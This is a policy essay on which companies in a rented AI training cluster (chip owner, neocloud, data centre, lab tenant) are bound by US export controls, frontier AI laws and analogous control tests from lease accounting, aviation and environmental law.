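A lab with its headquarters in the United States and no Chinese parent does not trigger the new control, however many chips it uses. In the usual form of the sample cluster, T is a US frontier lab, so the 12 million threshold does not matter, and N would not need a licence under 744.24 for a training run of any size in Norway.

T's own customers may complicate this. The rule covers computing provided indirectly "to or for" a Chinese-headquartered company. If such a company sent T enough requests to keep more than 300 chips constantly busy, BIS might say that the data centre was providing it with significant computing. T might reply that it sells answers from a model, not computing power. If BIS took the broader view, N would be the operator, but only T would have the customer list, because N cannot see T's users on bare metal.

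The tenant's nationality can also matter because of a separate part of the November rule. BIS now requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a higher risk that companies will divert the chips to somebody else. Chips for companies with a US headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the supplier files reports. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes these reports as monthly.

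S and N would qualify for this exemption in Malaysia because N is American. A British neocloud such as Nscale would not qualify by itself. But Morrison Foerster describes the exemption as covering American "ultimate consignees or end users", and a US lab that has sole use of the cluster looks very much like its end user. If BIS agrees, a British neocloud could avoid needing a licence by having T as its tenant, but it would need one if BIS treats the neocloud as the end user because it receives and runs the chips. In a shared cloud, the neocloud would more naturally count as the end user.

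The rule also does not appear to cover chips inside the United States. Although it refers to data centres "wherever located", it applies only when there is an export, a reexport or an in-country transfer, and renting out machines in Texas involves none of these. A Chinese-headquartered lab could therefore use N's cluster in Texas without triggering 744.24, although somebody would have to obtain a licence for the same service in Norway. Commerce's unfinished 2024 proposal would at least have required N to identify that lab.

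### Criticism and the bills in Congress

BIS is accepting comments until January 19, 2027, and Morrison Foerster has advised companies to consider objecting to the threshold and to the way the rule adds up linked sites. Both objections have some merit, because a four-rack threshold covers many customers who could not train a frontier model, and a neocloud may be unable to see the links its customers create. A higher threshold would reduce paperwork but make it easier for a determined lab to split its work among several providers and stay below the threshold with each.

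The way the government produced the rule has also drawn criticism. The Bureau of Industry and Security said in its announcement that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had ordered and written the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." Outside authorship may help explain why some of the rule's wording, including the list of owner, operator and other party, fits awkwardly with older export law, but it does not make the rule invalid.

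Two bills in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act and the Cloud Security Act, deal with the same problem. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026 and sent to the Senate, would give Commerce express power to control remote access to export-controlled items as it already controls shipments. BIS appears to have issued the November rule under its existing powers, since neither Morrison Foerster nor Wiley Rein mentions a new statute in its account of the rule's background.

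Such a statute would still matter now that the rule is in force. BIS currently has to find an export, a reexport or a transfer of a chip before it can require a licence, which causes the difficulties with existing services and with chips in Texas. If the law treated remote access as the controlled event, BIS could require the licence from the company that grants the access. That would usually be N, or H if H rented the cluster and supplied it to somebody else. S's title to the chips would matter much less.

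## Do laws on frontier AI bind the cluster operator or only the lab?

Export controls depend on where the chips are and who uses them, so they hardly affect an American lab that trains a dangerous model in Texas. Laws on frontier AI address that danger more directly. A 2023 US executive order and a 2024 California bill put duties on whoever held or ran the computers as well as on the lab, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024 and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The laws that California, New York and the European Union have adopted bind only the company that develops the model.

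### Cluster reports under Executive Order 14110

President Biden's order (Federal Register, 2023) told the Commerce Department to require two kinds of report. Companies developing powerful models, or showing an intent to, had to report on their training runs, who owned and possessed the model weights, and safety test results. Separately, anyone who would "acquire, develop, or possess" a large computing cluster had to report its existence, location and total computing power.

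The order set interim thresholds until Commerce could write its own. A model counted if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data was mainly biological sequences. A cluster counted if its machines were in a single data centre, had network links of over 100 gigabits per second, and could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations per second for AI training.

A cluster at that limit, running at 40% of its theoretical speed, would complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about 29 days. Reaching the limit would take 40,000 of the sample cluster's chips if their speed is measured on 16-bit numbers. They are about four times as fast on 4-bit numbers, and the order did not specify a format, so Commerce could have argued that 10,000 chips were enough to reach the limit.

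At least two companies, S and N, would have had to report the sample cluster. S acquired the chips, and N assembled them into a cluster and has physical custody of them. The order defined none of its three verbs, but in ordinary language N both developed and possesses the cluster. The overlap would have done little harm, since both reports would have contained the same few facts and N could have filed S's report on its behalf. D houses the machines but cannot use them. T can log in to every server but has no physical access to them, so it probably does not possess the cluster, though it would have had to report as a model developer.

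The order did not require the cluster report to name the customer, so officials would have had to connect N's report of a building with 1.25 × 10²⁰ operations per second of computing power to T's report that it was training a large model. Commerce proposed a rule in September 2024 to make the reports quarterly, but had not finished it when Trump revoked the order.

### What SB 1047 required of a cluster operator

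The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) used almost the same definition of a cluster. Its final text left out the condition that the machines be in one data centre, so linked buildings could have counted together.

The duties fell on "a person that operates a computing cluster" and applied when a customer used enough computing to train a *covered model*. Initially, this meant a model that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million of computing to train, with lower thresholds for adapting an existing covered model. The operator needed written policies for six tasks:

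1. Identify the prospective customer, including its business purpose, its means and source of payment, and its contact details.
2. Assess whether the customer intends to train a covered model.
3. If the customer repeatedly uses this much computing, validate the information and repeat the assessment before each use.
4. Keep the IP addresses from which the customer uses or administers the cluster, with dates and times.
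5. Keep records of these steps for seven years, and give them to the state's Attorney General on request.
6. Be able to promptly shut down any resources that the customer is using to train or run models.

N would have found the first two easy, since it negotiated a five-year contract with a company known for training large models. The third makes sense for a customer that rents a large cluster for a month and comes back later for another, but T uses its cluster continuously. N would have had to either treat the whole contract as one use, which would make the duty meaningless, or require T to announce each large run in advance, because N can't see runs being scheduled on bare metal.

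N would also have struggled to tell which runs the bill covered, because the test depended partly on price. A run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 28 million chip-hours on the sample cluster. If such chips rented for $3 an hour, the run would cost $83 million and the bill would not cover the model. T would reach $100 million after about 28 days instead of 23. The bill used the market price of cloud computing at the start of training, "as reasonably assessed by the developer", so N would have depended on T's estimate.

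The shutdown duty suited a dedicated cluster, because N could switch off every server without harming another customer. But the bill only required N to be able to shut the cluster down. It did not specify when N had to do so or which official could order a shutdown. The developer had a wider duty to be able to stop the training, the model itself and every copy under its control, and had to describe in detail when it would do so.

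The penalties for operators were small. N would have faced up to $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for a later one, capped at $10 million for related violations. At $3 per chip-hour, N earns $50,000 from the sample cluster in 20 minutes. A developer whose violation caused serious harm, or an imminent threat to public safety, could have owed 10% of the cost of the computing used to train its model, and 30% for a later violation.

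### Possess, operate and provide

SB 1047 would not have bound S, because S operates nothing. The bill did tell courts to disregard corporate formalities if affiliated companies had "purposely and unreasonably" arranged their structure to limit liability. That clause probably would not have applied to S, because N created S to satisfy lenders. Applying it to S would also have been unnecessary, since the bill would already have bound N as the operator.

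It is less clear that N alone operates the cluster, because T installs the operating systems and runs the scheduler. An engineer might well say that T operates the machines while N maintains them. But the bill defined a cluster as "a set of machines" and was written on the assumption that the operator and the customer were different people. N is the company that keeps the machines running for somebody else. Mowshowitz's commentary on the bill, *Guide to SB 1047*, likewise describes those affected as people who "operate and rent out" a very large cluster.

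The verb "provide" gives a third result, because it depends on who offers the service. Under Commerce's proposed cloud rule, the provider is N, or S if S signs the contract with T. The EU's AI Act also regulates "providers", but uses the word to mean the model's developer, so T is a provider under the Act and a provider's customer under the Commerce rule.

| Verb | S, chip owner | N, cluster operator | T, tenant | If T owned and ran the cluster |
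|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acquire, develop or possess (Executive Order 14110) | Bound, because it acquired the chips | Bound, because it assembled and holds them | Probably not bound for the cluster | T reports the cluster |
| Operate (SB 1047) | Not bound | Bound | Probably not, though it runs the system software | T is the operator but has no customer |
| Provide (proposed cloud rule) | Bound only if it contracts with T | Bound | Not bound | Nobody is bound |

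The last column shows the main weakness of duties that concern a customer. If T bought the chips and the building and hired N's engineers, it would operate a computing cluster under SB 1047, but all six duties applied only "when a customer utilizes compute resources", and T is not its own customer. Nobody would have had to keep a record of T's access for the Attorney General or assess whether T intended to train a covered model. T would still have needed a shutdown capability as a developer, but no outside company would have had its own.

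Under SB 1047, a lab that runs its own cluster could have made itself a customer by putting the cluster in a subsidiary, but the subsidiary would then have been checking its own parent. The bill would therefore have placed an outside check on labs that rent, but none on a company like Google when it trains models on its own machines. Executive Order 14110's duty to report possession of a cluster had no such gap, because somebody always possesses the chips.

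### How the laws in force define the developer

California's second attempt, *SB 53*, became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. It defines a frontier developer as "a person who has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model". A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including the developer's later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The heaviest duties fall on "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, they must write, follow and publish a framework for dealing with catastrophic harms, and publish a transparency report when they release a new model.

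The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 defined a large developer as "a person that has trained at least one frontier model" and had spent over $100 million on computing for such models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act that December after legislators agreed to amend it to use California's terms and revenue threshold. The amended Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois has since passed a law too, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states' laws as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

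New York's change from a spending test to a revenue test matters for companies that rent. A new lab with wealthy investors and no products could rent the whole sample cluster at $3 per chip-hour, or about $1.3 billion a year. It would meet the original spending test within about four weeks of starting its first large run. Under the revenue test, it would not be a *large* frontier developer and would have only the lighter duties that apply to every frontier developer.

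The EU's AI Act defines a provider as a person or body that "develops an AI system or a general-purpose AI model", or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a total the sample cluster could reach in just over two days. The provider of such a model must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft.

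The California, New York and EU definitions all depend on who trains or develops the model, not on who owns the chips, so T has the same duties whether it trains on N's cluster or its own. The definitions agree on this point even though CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares American state bills with approaches abroad, finds disagreement over key definitions and scope.

N would meet these definitions only if it did the training itself. If N's engineers trained a model to T's specification, T would still be the EU provider once it released the model, because the Act covers a company that has a model developed for it. In California, N might count as the person who "trained" the model and T as the person who "initiated" the training, but N would do neither if it only rented out bare metal.

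### What renting changes for the lab

T's duties stay the same, but T needs other companies' help to perform them. The EU Act requires providers of systemic-risk models to secure "the physical infrastructure of the model" as well as the model itself. In the sample cluster, that infrastructure includes doors that D guards and firmware that N patches. SB 1047 would also have required developers to protect physically against unauthorised access. A large developer in California must explain in its framework how it secures unreleased weights, which sit on N's servers during training.

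The EU also requires documentation of a model's known or estimated energy consumption. D has the meters, but T could estimate consumption from the computing it used.

Laws that bind only the lab can affect the neocloud and the data center company indirectly, through the promises the lab obtains in its contracts. The lab can demand background checks on the neocloud's technicians, or a right to inspect the building. If the neocloud breaks such a promise, the lab can sue, but the regulator can act only against the lab. How well this works depends on the lab's bargaining power. A lab that takes all of a neocloud's capacity can probably get the terms it wants, while a smaller lab may have to accept a standard contract.

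### Federal bills and Amodei's outline

Congress had not passed a frontier AI law by early December 2026, so no federal statute had displaced the state laws. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot by itself override a state statute.

A House draft from June by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would preempt state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In July, Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among the cosponsors. It would set uniform national standards for audits, incident reports and risk assessments, with duties that vary with the size of the developer (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). A Senate draft, reported in September,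 would go further. It would put a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

A federal law that overrides state law broadly enough could also prevent a state from reviving SB 1047's duties for cluster operators, even if the federal law imposed no such duties itself.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published his own outline for legislation on November 30. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) names five principles: risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI that improves itself without human involvement), and pacing the frontier as a whole. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) gives the details. Companies would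 assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or started using one internally. Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, would test the models, and the government could block internal training as well as public release. Evaluators would work inside each frontier company with "roughly employee-like access".

All five principles target frontier AI companies. Amodei separately wants to block China's remote access to data centres, which would affect neoclouds, as the November export rule already does. But a training run by an American lab would create no duty for N. *Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework*, published in June (Anthropic, 2026), also puts its obligations on frontier developers, and it proposes public investment in resilience to biological attacks and cyberattacks. Anthropic would be subject to these rules itself, so it is not simply trying to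 pass the burden to its suppliers.

Amodei opposes using a federal law to stop states from acting. He argues that a federal bill should be "primarily a floor rather than a ceiling" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). Under such a bill, states could add duties for cluster operators.

The prospects for any of this are uncertain. Stanton reports that federal legislation has largely stalled and that Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton he expects the Trump administration to veto whatever they pass.

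### Why the infrastructure duties disappeared

The duties in Executive Order 14110 ended because Trump revoked the whole order. A second order three days later, reproduced in the U.S. Code, directed officials to review everything agencies had done under the revoked order. Its stated purpose was to remove barriers to American leadership in AI. That is a general objection to Biden's approach and gives no specific reason for ending the cluster reports.

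California legislators kept the operator duties in the final version of SB 1047. A state Senate analysis of an earlier version contains the same definition of a cluster as the final text. A later Assembly analysis lists the requirements that operators know the customer and be able to shut down its resources. The committee amendments it describes changed other provisions, such as those on third-party audits and the power to update the definition of a covered model. The final bill did make one allowance for privacy by letting operators ask a corporate customer for company contact details instead of information that identifies an individual.

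Newsom's veto then ended the whole bill. His message described the duties on "those providing the computing power", but he objected to the bill's focus on the largest and most expensive models. He argued that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, and that the bill took no account of whether an AI system was used in a high-risk setting.

State Senator Scott Wiener wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53. He presented SB 53 as building on the recommendations of an expert group that Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047. The group emphasised developer transparency, whistleblower protections and incident reporting. SB 53 kept SB 1047's whistleblower protections and its plan for a public computing cluster, but dropped the duties for private cluster operators. Neither Newsom nor Wiener seems to have publicly explained that omission, though lobbying, privacy and a wish for a simpler bill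 are all plausible reasons.

### Undeclared developers, false reports and refused orders

A law that binds only developers still applies to a developer that hides, but a regulator can't enforce it without finding out that the developer exists. If a tenant trained a model above the threshold and told nobody, the neocloud would know that the tenant had 50,000 chips, but no frontier AI law would require the neocloud to tell the state. Amodei made a related point about self-regulation, warning that "all it takes is the defection of one company" to endanger the public.

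SB 1047 would have helped less than its list of duties suggests. N would have recorded whether T intended to train a covered model but given the record to the Attorney General only on request, and the Attorney General would have needed a reason to ask. Under Executive Order 14110, the government would have learned about the cluster but not that T was using it. Together the two might have worked, because officials could have compared the list of clusters with the list of declared developers, then asked N who was using any cluster that had no declared developer.

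This problem may be small for the biggest labs. Clusters of this size need lenders, power contracts and local approval, and journalists and securities filings have already revealed much about Denton and River Bend. A foreign lab that rents through an unfamiliar subsidiary, or a new company with private backers, would be easier to miss.

A declared developer might instead send a false report. Suppose T states that a run took 9 × 10²⁵ operations, just below the Californian threshold, when it took twice that. SB 53 forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but an official who has only T's figures can't easily detect one. N's network records could cast doubt on T's figure, because the real run would have kept the same chips busy for about twice as long as a run of the reported size. A law that bound N could require it to keep and produce those records.

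Amodei's embedded evaluators might do this better, since they could look at T's job list and test results. Whistleblowers can also expose a false report, and SB 53 protects some of them. Both depend on people inside the lab seeing the relevant work, whereas N's records come from outside the lab. Neither helps with a developer that has not declared itself, because nobody would have placed evaluators there.

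N's records would be less useful for reports about incidents. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* examines the duty of frontier model providers to report incidents under the Act. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a public library of software, and has not said whether it reported a breach of an Australian government health portal the following month. LawAI thinks uncertainty about which incidents the law covers may be part of the explanation. N might have a log of unusual traffic from such an incident, but it could rarely tell what a model had done or whether the law required a report. Defining reportable incidents more clearly would help more than requiring N to report them too.

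A law that binds only the lab makes it harder to enforce an order the lab refuses. SB 53 gives California no power to halt a training run. The European Commission can require a provider to withdraw a model from the market, but the provider might still run it internally. Amodei's outline would let the government block training, but the order would go to the lab. If T ignored the order, or had lost control of its systems, officials would need N or D to shut off the machines.

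An American court's injunction against T can also bind anyone who knows about it and actively helps T disobey it, which could include a neocloud that keeps the servers running. But the government would first have to go to court and would need to know which neocloud to notify. T might have copies of the model at several sites, and no frontier AI law requires T to give the government a list of those sites.

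N might be reluctant to act without a court order. It has a five-year contract to supply computing, and if it cut T off at an official's informal request, T could sue for breach. A statute could remove that risk by requiring N to obey a properly issued stop order and protecting it from liability when it does. SB 1047 did neither. It would have required N to have a working shutdown switch, but left N to decide whether to use it and risk a lawsuit from T, its only customer on the site.

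## How do other fields of law decide who controls a leased asset?

California's SB 1047 would have imposed duties on a person that "operates" a computing cluster, but it is arguable who that is when T installs the operating system and N replaces failed servers. Other fields of law have more exact answers. Companies have long leased ships, aircraft and factories, so accountants, aviation regulators and judges have each developed a test of effective control, meaning practical power over the asset rather than legal title. The tests give different answers for the sample cluster because they serve different purposes.

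The answer can also depend on how N and T divide the work, so it helps to compare two contracts, keeping everything else about the sample cluster the same. Under a *managed contract*, N's engineers run the operating systems, the network and the scheduler, and T sends in jobs. CoreWeave sells something like this with Mission Control, its software for security, monitoring and operations. Under a *hardware contract*, T's engineers run all of that software, and N only supplies and repairs the servers. The sample cluster as first described lies between the two, but closer to the hardware contract.

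### Lease accounting

A company that leases equipment must usually report the future payments as a liability, while one that buys a service reports the cost as it receives the service. At $3 per chip-hour, T would pay N about $6.6 billion over five years, so T has a strong interest in whether the contract counts as a lease or a service. Accountants therefore need a test that companies can't avoid by renaming the contract.

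Under the IFRS Foundation's *International Financial Reporting Standard 16 Leases* (IFRS 16), a contract contains a lease if the customer pays to control the use of an identified asset for a set period. The customer has that control if it gets substantially all the economic benefits of using the asset and can direct how the asset is used. Companies in most countries outside the United States use this test. American companies follow ASC 842, which defines a lease in nearly the same way.

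**Identified asset.** An asset can be identified explicitly in the contract, or implicitly when the supplier makes it available. T's contract need not list serial numbers if the only chips that N can supply are the 50,000 in D's building. A physically distinct part of a larger asset, such as one floor of a building, also qualifies. A share of a fibre-optic cable's capacity qualifies only if it is substantially all of that capacity.

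That exception could matter for neoclouds, which keep some spare machines. Lockwood, a researcher who keeps notes on the industry, writes that CoreWeave guarantees a customer exclusive access to perhaps 95% of a set of GPUs each month. In the sample cluster, that would be 47,500 chips, which probably counts as substantially all of them.

**Substitution rights.** The customer does not control an identified asset if the supplier has the right and practical ability to replace it throughout the contract, and would gain more from the swap than it would cost. Swaps for repairs or upgrades don't count. The possibility that someone else will offer an above-market price for the asset counts only if such an offer was likely when the contract began.

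N fails both parts of this test, and failing either one would be enough to decide the matter. It has no other 50,000 chips to offer T, and it would gain nothing by interrupting T's work to move it. In 2023 the committee that interprets IFRS 16 considered a battery supplier that could swap its batteries for similar ones but would not profit from doing so (IFRS Foundation, 2023). The staff paper on the case, the IFRS Foundation's *Definition of a Lease*, treats the customer as directing the use of each battery.

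A rack or even the whole cluster is a more natural unit to judge than a single chip. Under IFRS 16, an asset is a separate part of a lease only if it is not highly dependent on the other leased assets in the contract, and a large training run needs thousands of chips working together. N would find a rack or cluster harder to replace than a single server.

**Economic benefits.** T passes this step easily because it has exclusive use of the cluster, which is the standard's example of getting substantially all the benefits. The benefits have to come from using the asset. In 2021, the committee decided that an electricity retailer was not leasing a wind farm when it received the farm's renewable energy credits and a payment tied to the price of power, but had no right to the electricity. Likewise, an investor who received a share of N's revenue but no computing would not control the chips.

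A customer directs an asset's use if it can change the purpose and manner of that use during the contract, for example by deciding what the asset produces, when and how much. Operating or maintaining the asset is not normally enough. In 2020 the committee applied this test to a five-year contract for a ship that the supplier operated and maintained. The contract fixed many decisions about the ship's use in advance, but the customer made the rest, and the committee concluded that the customer had leased the ship.

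By the same reasoning, T directs the use of the chips under both contracts, because it decides which models to train, when to start and how much computing to give each one. N's engineers may run every server, but they do so to carry out T's decisions.

N might forbid some uses, such as cryptocurrency mining. IFRS 16 treats such restrictions as "protective rights", which limit what the customer may do but don't give the supplier control. Australia's accounting standards board, the AASB, publishes the standard's official examples. In one, a customer has exclusive use of ten rail cars, which the supplier may swap only for servicing or repair. The customer controls the cars even though the supplier restricts the cargo. The lease doesn't include the supplier's locomotive, because the contract doesn't identify a particular one.

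A managed contract would therefore contain both a lease of the chips and a service, which is N's work in running them. IFRS 16 requires companies to account for the two separately, though a customer may choose to combine them. This is a useful precedent for AI law because T can control what the chips are used for while N is in charge of keeping them running under the same contract.

### How CoreWeave describes its contracts

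CoreWeave reaches a different conclusion in its accounts from the one reached here for N. It treats its customer contracts as services because it generally keeps the right to choose the servers, which is an argument about substitution. CoreWeave reported a revenue backlog of $66.8 billion at the end of 2025, including "remaining performance obligations", the accounting term for what a supplier has promised customers but not yet delivered.

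CoreWeave is also a large lessee. Fortune (2025) reported that it had $34 billion in scheduled payments on leases due to begin by 2028. These leases are presumably mainly for data centres. A single site can thus involve both a lease between the landlord and CoreWeave and a service contract between CoreWeave and the lab. The lease and the service contract are consistent if CoreWeave rents a particular building but can choose which servers to use for each customer.

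In a building with one tenant, the neocloud has a real choice of which machines to use only if it has similar ones elsewhere and would gain by moving the tenant to them. Outsiders can't tell whether both conditions hold for a particular contract without seeing its terms.

The supplier and the customer can reach different conclusions about whether the same contract is a lease. Under IFRS 16, a customer that can't readily tell whether the supplier's right to swap machines is real must assume that it isn't. T could therefore report a lease while N, which knows more about its spare machines, reports a service. If a law bound "the lessee" of a cluster and used the accounting definition, N and T could disagree about whether it covered T. The law would also give T another reason to negotiate for a contract that looks like a service.

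### Wet and dry leases of aircraft

Aviation regulators care more about who operates an aircraft than who owns it. In a wet lease, the lessor provides an entire aircraft and at least one crew member; in a dry lease, it provides only the aircraft. *Truth in Leasing* (2016), a guide from the US Federal Aviation Administration, explains that the lessor normally has *operational control* in a wet lease and the lessee in a dry one. Operational control means authority over "initiating, conducting or terminating a flight", and whoever has it must comply with the safety rules.

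The distinction matters because a charter company, which carries people for money, needs a certificate and must meet stricter standards for pilots and maintenance than someone who leases an aircraft for private use. Some companies avoid those standards with what the FAA calls a "sham dry lease". The contract names the customer as the operator, but the leasing company still services and flies the aircraft. The customer may not realise that it has taken on legal responsibility for the flight.

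N could try something similar by naming T as the cluster's operator in the managed contract. If an AI law bound the operator, N would then pass its duties to T while N's own engineers kept running the machines.

The FAA looks past such clauses. Even if a contract is called a dry lease and expressly gives the lessee tasks such as dispatch and fuelling, the FAA may examine how the flights actually work. It suggests seven groups of questions for finding the real operator, whatever the lease is called. Most of them have a rough equivalent for a cluster:

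| FAA's question | Equivalent on the cluster | Managed contract | Hardware contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who assigns aircraft and crew, and starts and ends flights? | Who assigns servers, and starts and ends jobs? | N, at T's request | T |
| Whom do the pilots work for? | Whom do the system engineers work for? | N | T |
| Who maintains the aircraft? | Who repairs the servers? | N | N |
| Who checks before departure that the flight follows the rules? | Who checks a training run before it starts? | T for the model, N for the machines | T |
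| Who decides on fuel and pays for it? | Who arranges and pays for electricity? | N, through D | N, through D |

The FAA considers a lessor who supplies the crew, fuel and maintenance along with the aircraft to be the operator. Under the managed contract, N supplies the equivalent of all three, so N would be the operator. Under the hardware contract, T supplies the equivalent of the crew, so T would be the operator even though N still repairs the servers. N and T could also share control, since the FAA warns lessees that responsibility for any one of the listed tasks gives them some operational control.

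A lease is not necessarily dry just because different companies supply the aircraft and the crew. NATA (2018), an American air transport association, quotes an FAA letter saying the agency looks for evidence that the companies "acted in concert" to supply both as a package. The agency also considers whether the lessee was free to hire a crew elsewhere.

The distinction between dry and wet leases would help in analyzing River Bend, if Anthropic does lease its chips there from one company while Fluidstack runs them. If Anthropic chose Fluidstack freely and could replace it, the arrangement would resemble a dry lease with a hired crew. If Anthropic had to take both suppliers together, it would be more like a wet lease.

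In 2020, the FAA revised its guidance on leases, which gives inspectors the definitions of operational control and wet leases (FAA 2020). The business aviation association NBAA (2020) described the guidance as part of a campaign against illegal charters. Companies were evidently still disguising who operated their flights, despite years of clear definitions.

### Choosing a destination and flying there

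Accountants and the FAA can disagree about who controls the same journey. Under IFRS 16, choosing a ship's destination is one of the standard examples of directing its use. A group that charters an aircraft also chooses the destination, but the FAA treats the charter company as the operator because its crew makes the decisions that keep the flight safe.

Under the managed contract, T resembles the charter group because it sets the goal of the work and N carries it out. T would have control under lease accounting, but N would have it under aviation law.

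The better test for AI depends on the danger. If a thief might steal model weights through a badly maintained server, the party running the server matters most, as the party operating the aircraft does in aviation. If the danger is the model itself, the important decisions are what to train it on, which abilities to give it and whether to continue after a worrying test result. These are decisions about purpose, and T makes them under either contract. An AI law that copied the aviation test for every duty would sometimes hold N responsible for a model it cannot inspect.

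### Owners and operators of polluted sites

The main US law on cleaning up toxic waste is the Comprehensive Environmental Response, Compensation, and Liability Act of 1980 (CERCLA), often called Superfund. It makes both the owner and the operator of a polluted facility liable for the cost. An owner may have to pay even if somebody else caused the pollution.

An owner rule like this would bind both S, which owns the sample cluster's chips, and D, which owns the building, because a "facility" under CERCLA can be equipment or a structure. S would be a poor source of compensation because its lenders have a prior claim on nearly everything it owns. The operator rule is therefore more useful, but CERCLA defines an operator only as a person "operating" a facility.

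The Supreme Court had to define "operator" in *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), which FindLaw reproduces. A chemical plant near Muskegon, Michigan, had polluted its surroundings for years. A wholly owned subsidiary of CPC International owned the plant from 1965 to 1972. The US government wanted CPC to help pay for a cleanup costing tens of millions of dollars, although CPC itself had never owned the plant.

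The Court described two ways a parent company could be liable. First, a court can disregard the separation between parent and subsidiary if the owners have misused it, for example to commit fraud. Owning and supervising a subsidiary is not misuse. Second, the parent can be liable for its own actions if it runs the facility itself, but running the subsidiary is not enough.

To be an operator, a company must "manage, direct, or conduct operations specifically related to pollution", which covers the leakage or disposal of hazardous waste and decisions about complying with environmental rules. The Court thought the lower courts should look again at the role of one CPC employee, who held no position in the subsidiary but played a conspicuous part in handling the plant's toxic risks. It did not decide whether his work made CPC an operator.

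Under this reasoning, owning S, the special-purpose chip owner, would not make N liable. But N would be an operator because its own engineers run the machines under the managed contract. A regulator would not need to prove that N created S for an improper purpose.

The words "specifically related" are just as important. The same facility can have different operators for different harms, because a company must be involved in the activity that causes the harm. On the sample cluster, a similar test would produce something like this:

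| Harm | Operator under the managed contract | Operator under the hardware contract |
|---|---|---|
| A thief carries a server out of the building | D and N | D and N |
| A hacker gets in through the operating system | N | T |
| A hacker gets in through unpatched firmware | N | N, if firmware counts as part of its repairs |
| T trains a model with dangerous abilities | T | T |

Courts have also had to decide when outside influence over a business amounts to operating it. In *FMC Corporation v. United States Department of Commerce*, decided before *Bestfoods*, a federal appeals court held that the US government had been an operator because it was closely involved in wartime production. Chief Judge Sloviter dissented, objecting to liability for "coordinating and steering" private industry.

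The same court later decided *PPG Industries v. United States* under the *Bestfoods* test. The government had regulated chromium production and controlled its distribution during the Second World War, according to Alston & Bird's *Environmental & Land Use Briefing* (2020). This time the court held that the government was not an operator, because it had not managed the plant's waste. Similarly, T would be responsible for N's firmware only if it took part in decisions about the firmware, and bargaining power over N would not be enough.

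### The exemption for lenders

Lenders often hold some form of title to a borrower's property as security, which could make them owners under CERCLA. But the statute exempts a lender that holds title mainly to protect its loan and does not take part in managing the facility.

In 1990 a federal appeals court suggested that a lender could lose the exemption just by being able to influence how a borrower handled waste. Banks worried that ordinary loan conditions would make them liable, and in 1996 Congress amended the statute. A lender now takes part in management only if it actually controls either environmental compliance or the facility's operations as a whole. Having an unused right to intervene, monitoring the borrower or requiring it to obey the law is not enough.

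If a borrower defaults, the lender can foreclose on the facility and keep it running without losing the exemption. The lender must not have taken part in management before foreclosure, and it must try to sell or re-lease the facility as soon as is commercially reasonable.

Under a similar rule for AI clusters, S's lenders would be exempt as long as they only collected payments, read N's reports and held their pledge over S's shares. S would not be exempt, because it is the borrower. A company that buys chips and leases them to a lab is a harder case. CERCLA can treat a lease as lending if the lessor did not initially choose the facility and does not control its daily operation or maintenance. A lessor that only financed chips the lab chose might qualify, but a neocloud that chose and maintained the chips would not.

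The exemption lets banks finance a risky industry without having to run it. It may also give them a reason to know as little as possible about safety, since a lender that gets too involved in a borrower's compliance could lose its protection. The 1996 amendment reduces this problem by letting lenders inspect and set conditions without losing it.

### The gas turbines at Southaven

A lawsuit near Memphis raises the question of who operates leased equipment at an AI site. The lab xAI, now part of SpaceX, powers its Colossus 2 data centre partly with gas turbines in Southaven, Mississippi. In April 2026, the civil rights organisation NAACP sued xAI and its wholly owned subsidiary MZX Tech, alleging that the turbines needed Clean Air Act permits and had none.

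According to the NAACP's *Complaint* (2026), MZX Tech bought the site in July 2025, and the two companies installed 27 turbines there between August and December, with a combined capacity of at least 495 MW. The NAACP estimates that the turbines could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, and a plant that could emit 250 tons needs a permit before construction. The maximum penalty is $124,426 per day of violation.

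MZX Tech owns the land, and the NAACP alleges that MZX Tech also owns and operates the plant. But the Daily Memphian's *XAI threatened with lawsuit under Clean Air Act* (2026) names Solaris Energy Infrastructure, a Texas company, as operating turbines alongside xAI. Solaris makes much of its money by renting out power equipment. Its *Form 10-Q* (2025) lists $672 million of equipment held for lease in June 2025, nearly twice the figure six months earlier. The NAACP did not sue Solaris, and it is not clear which of the Southaven turbines Solaris owned or how much its staff were involved in running them.

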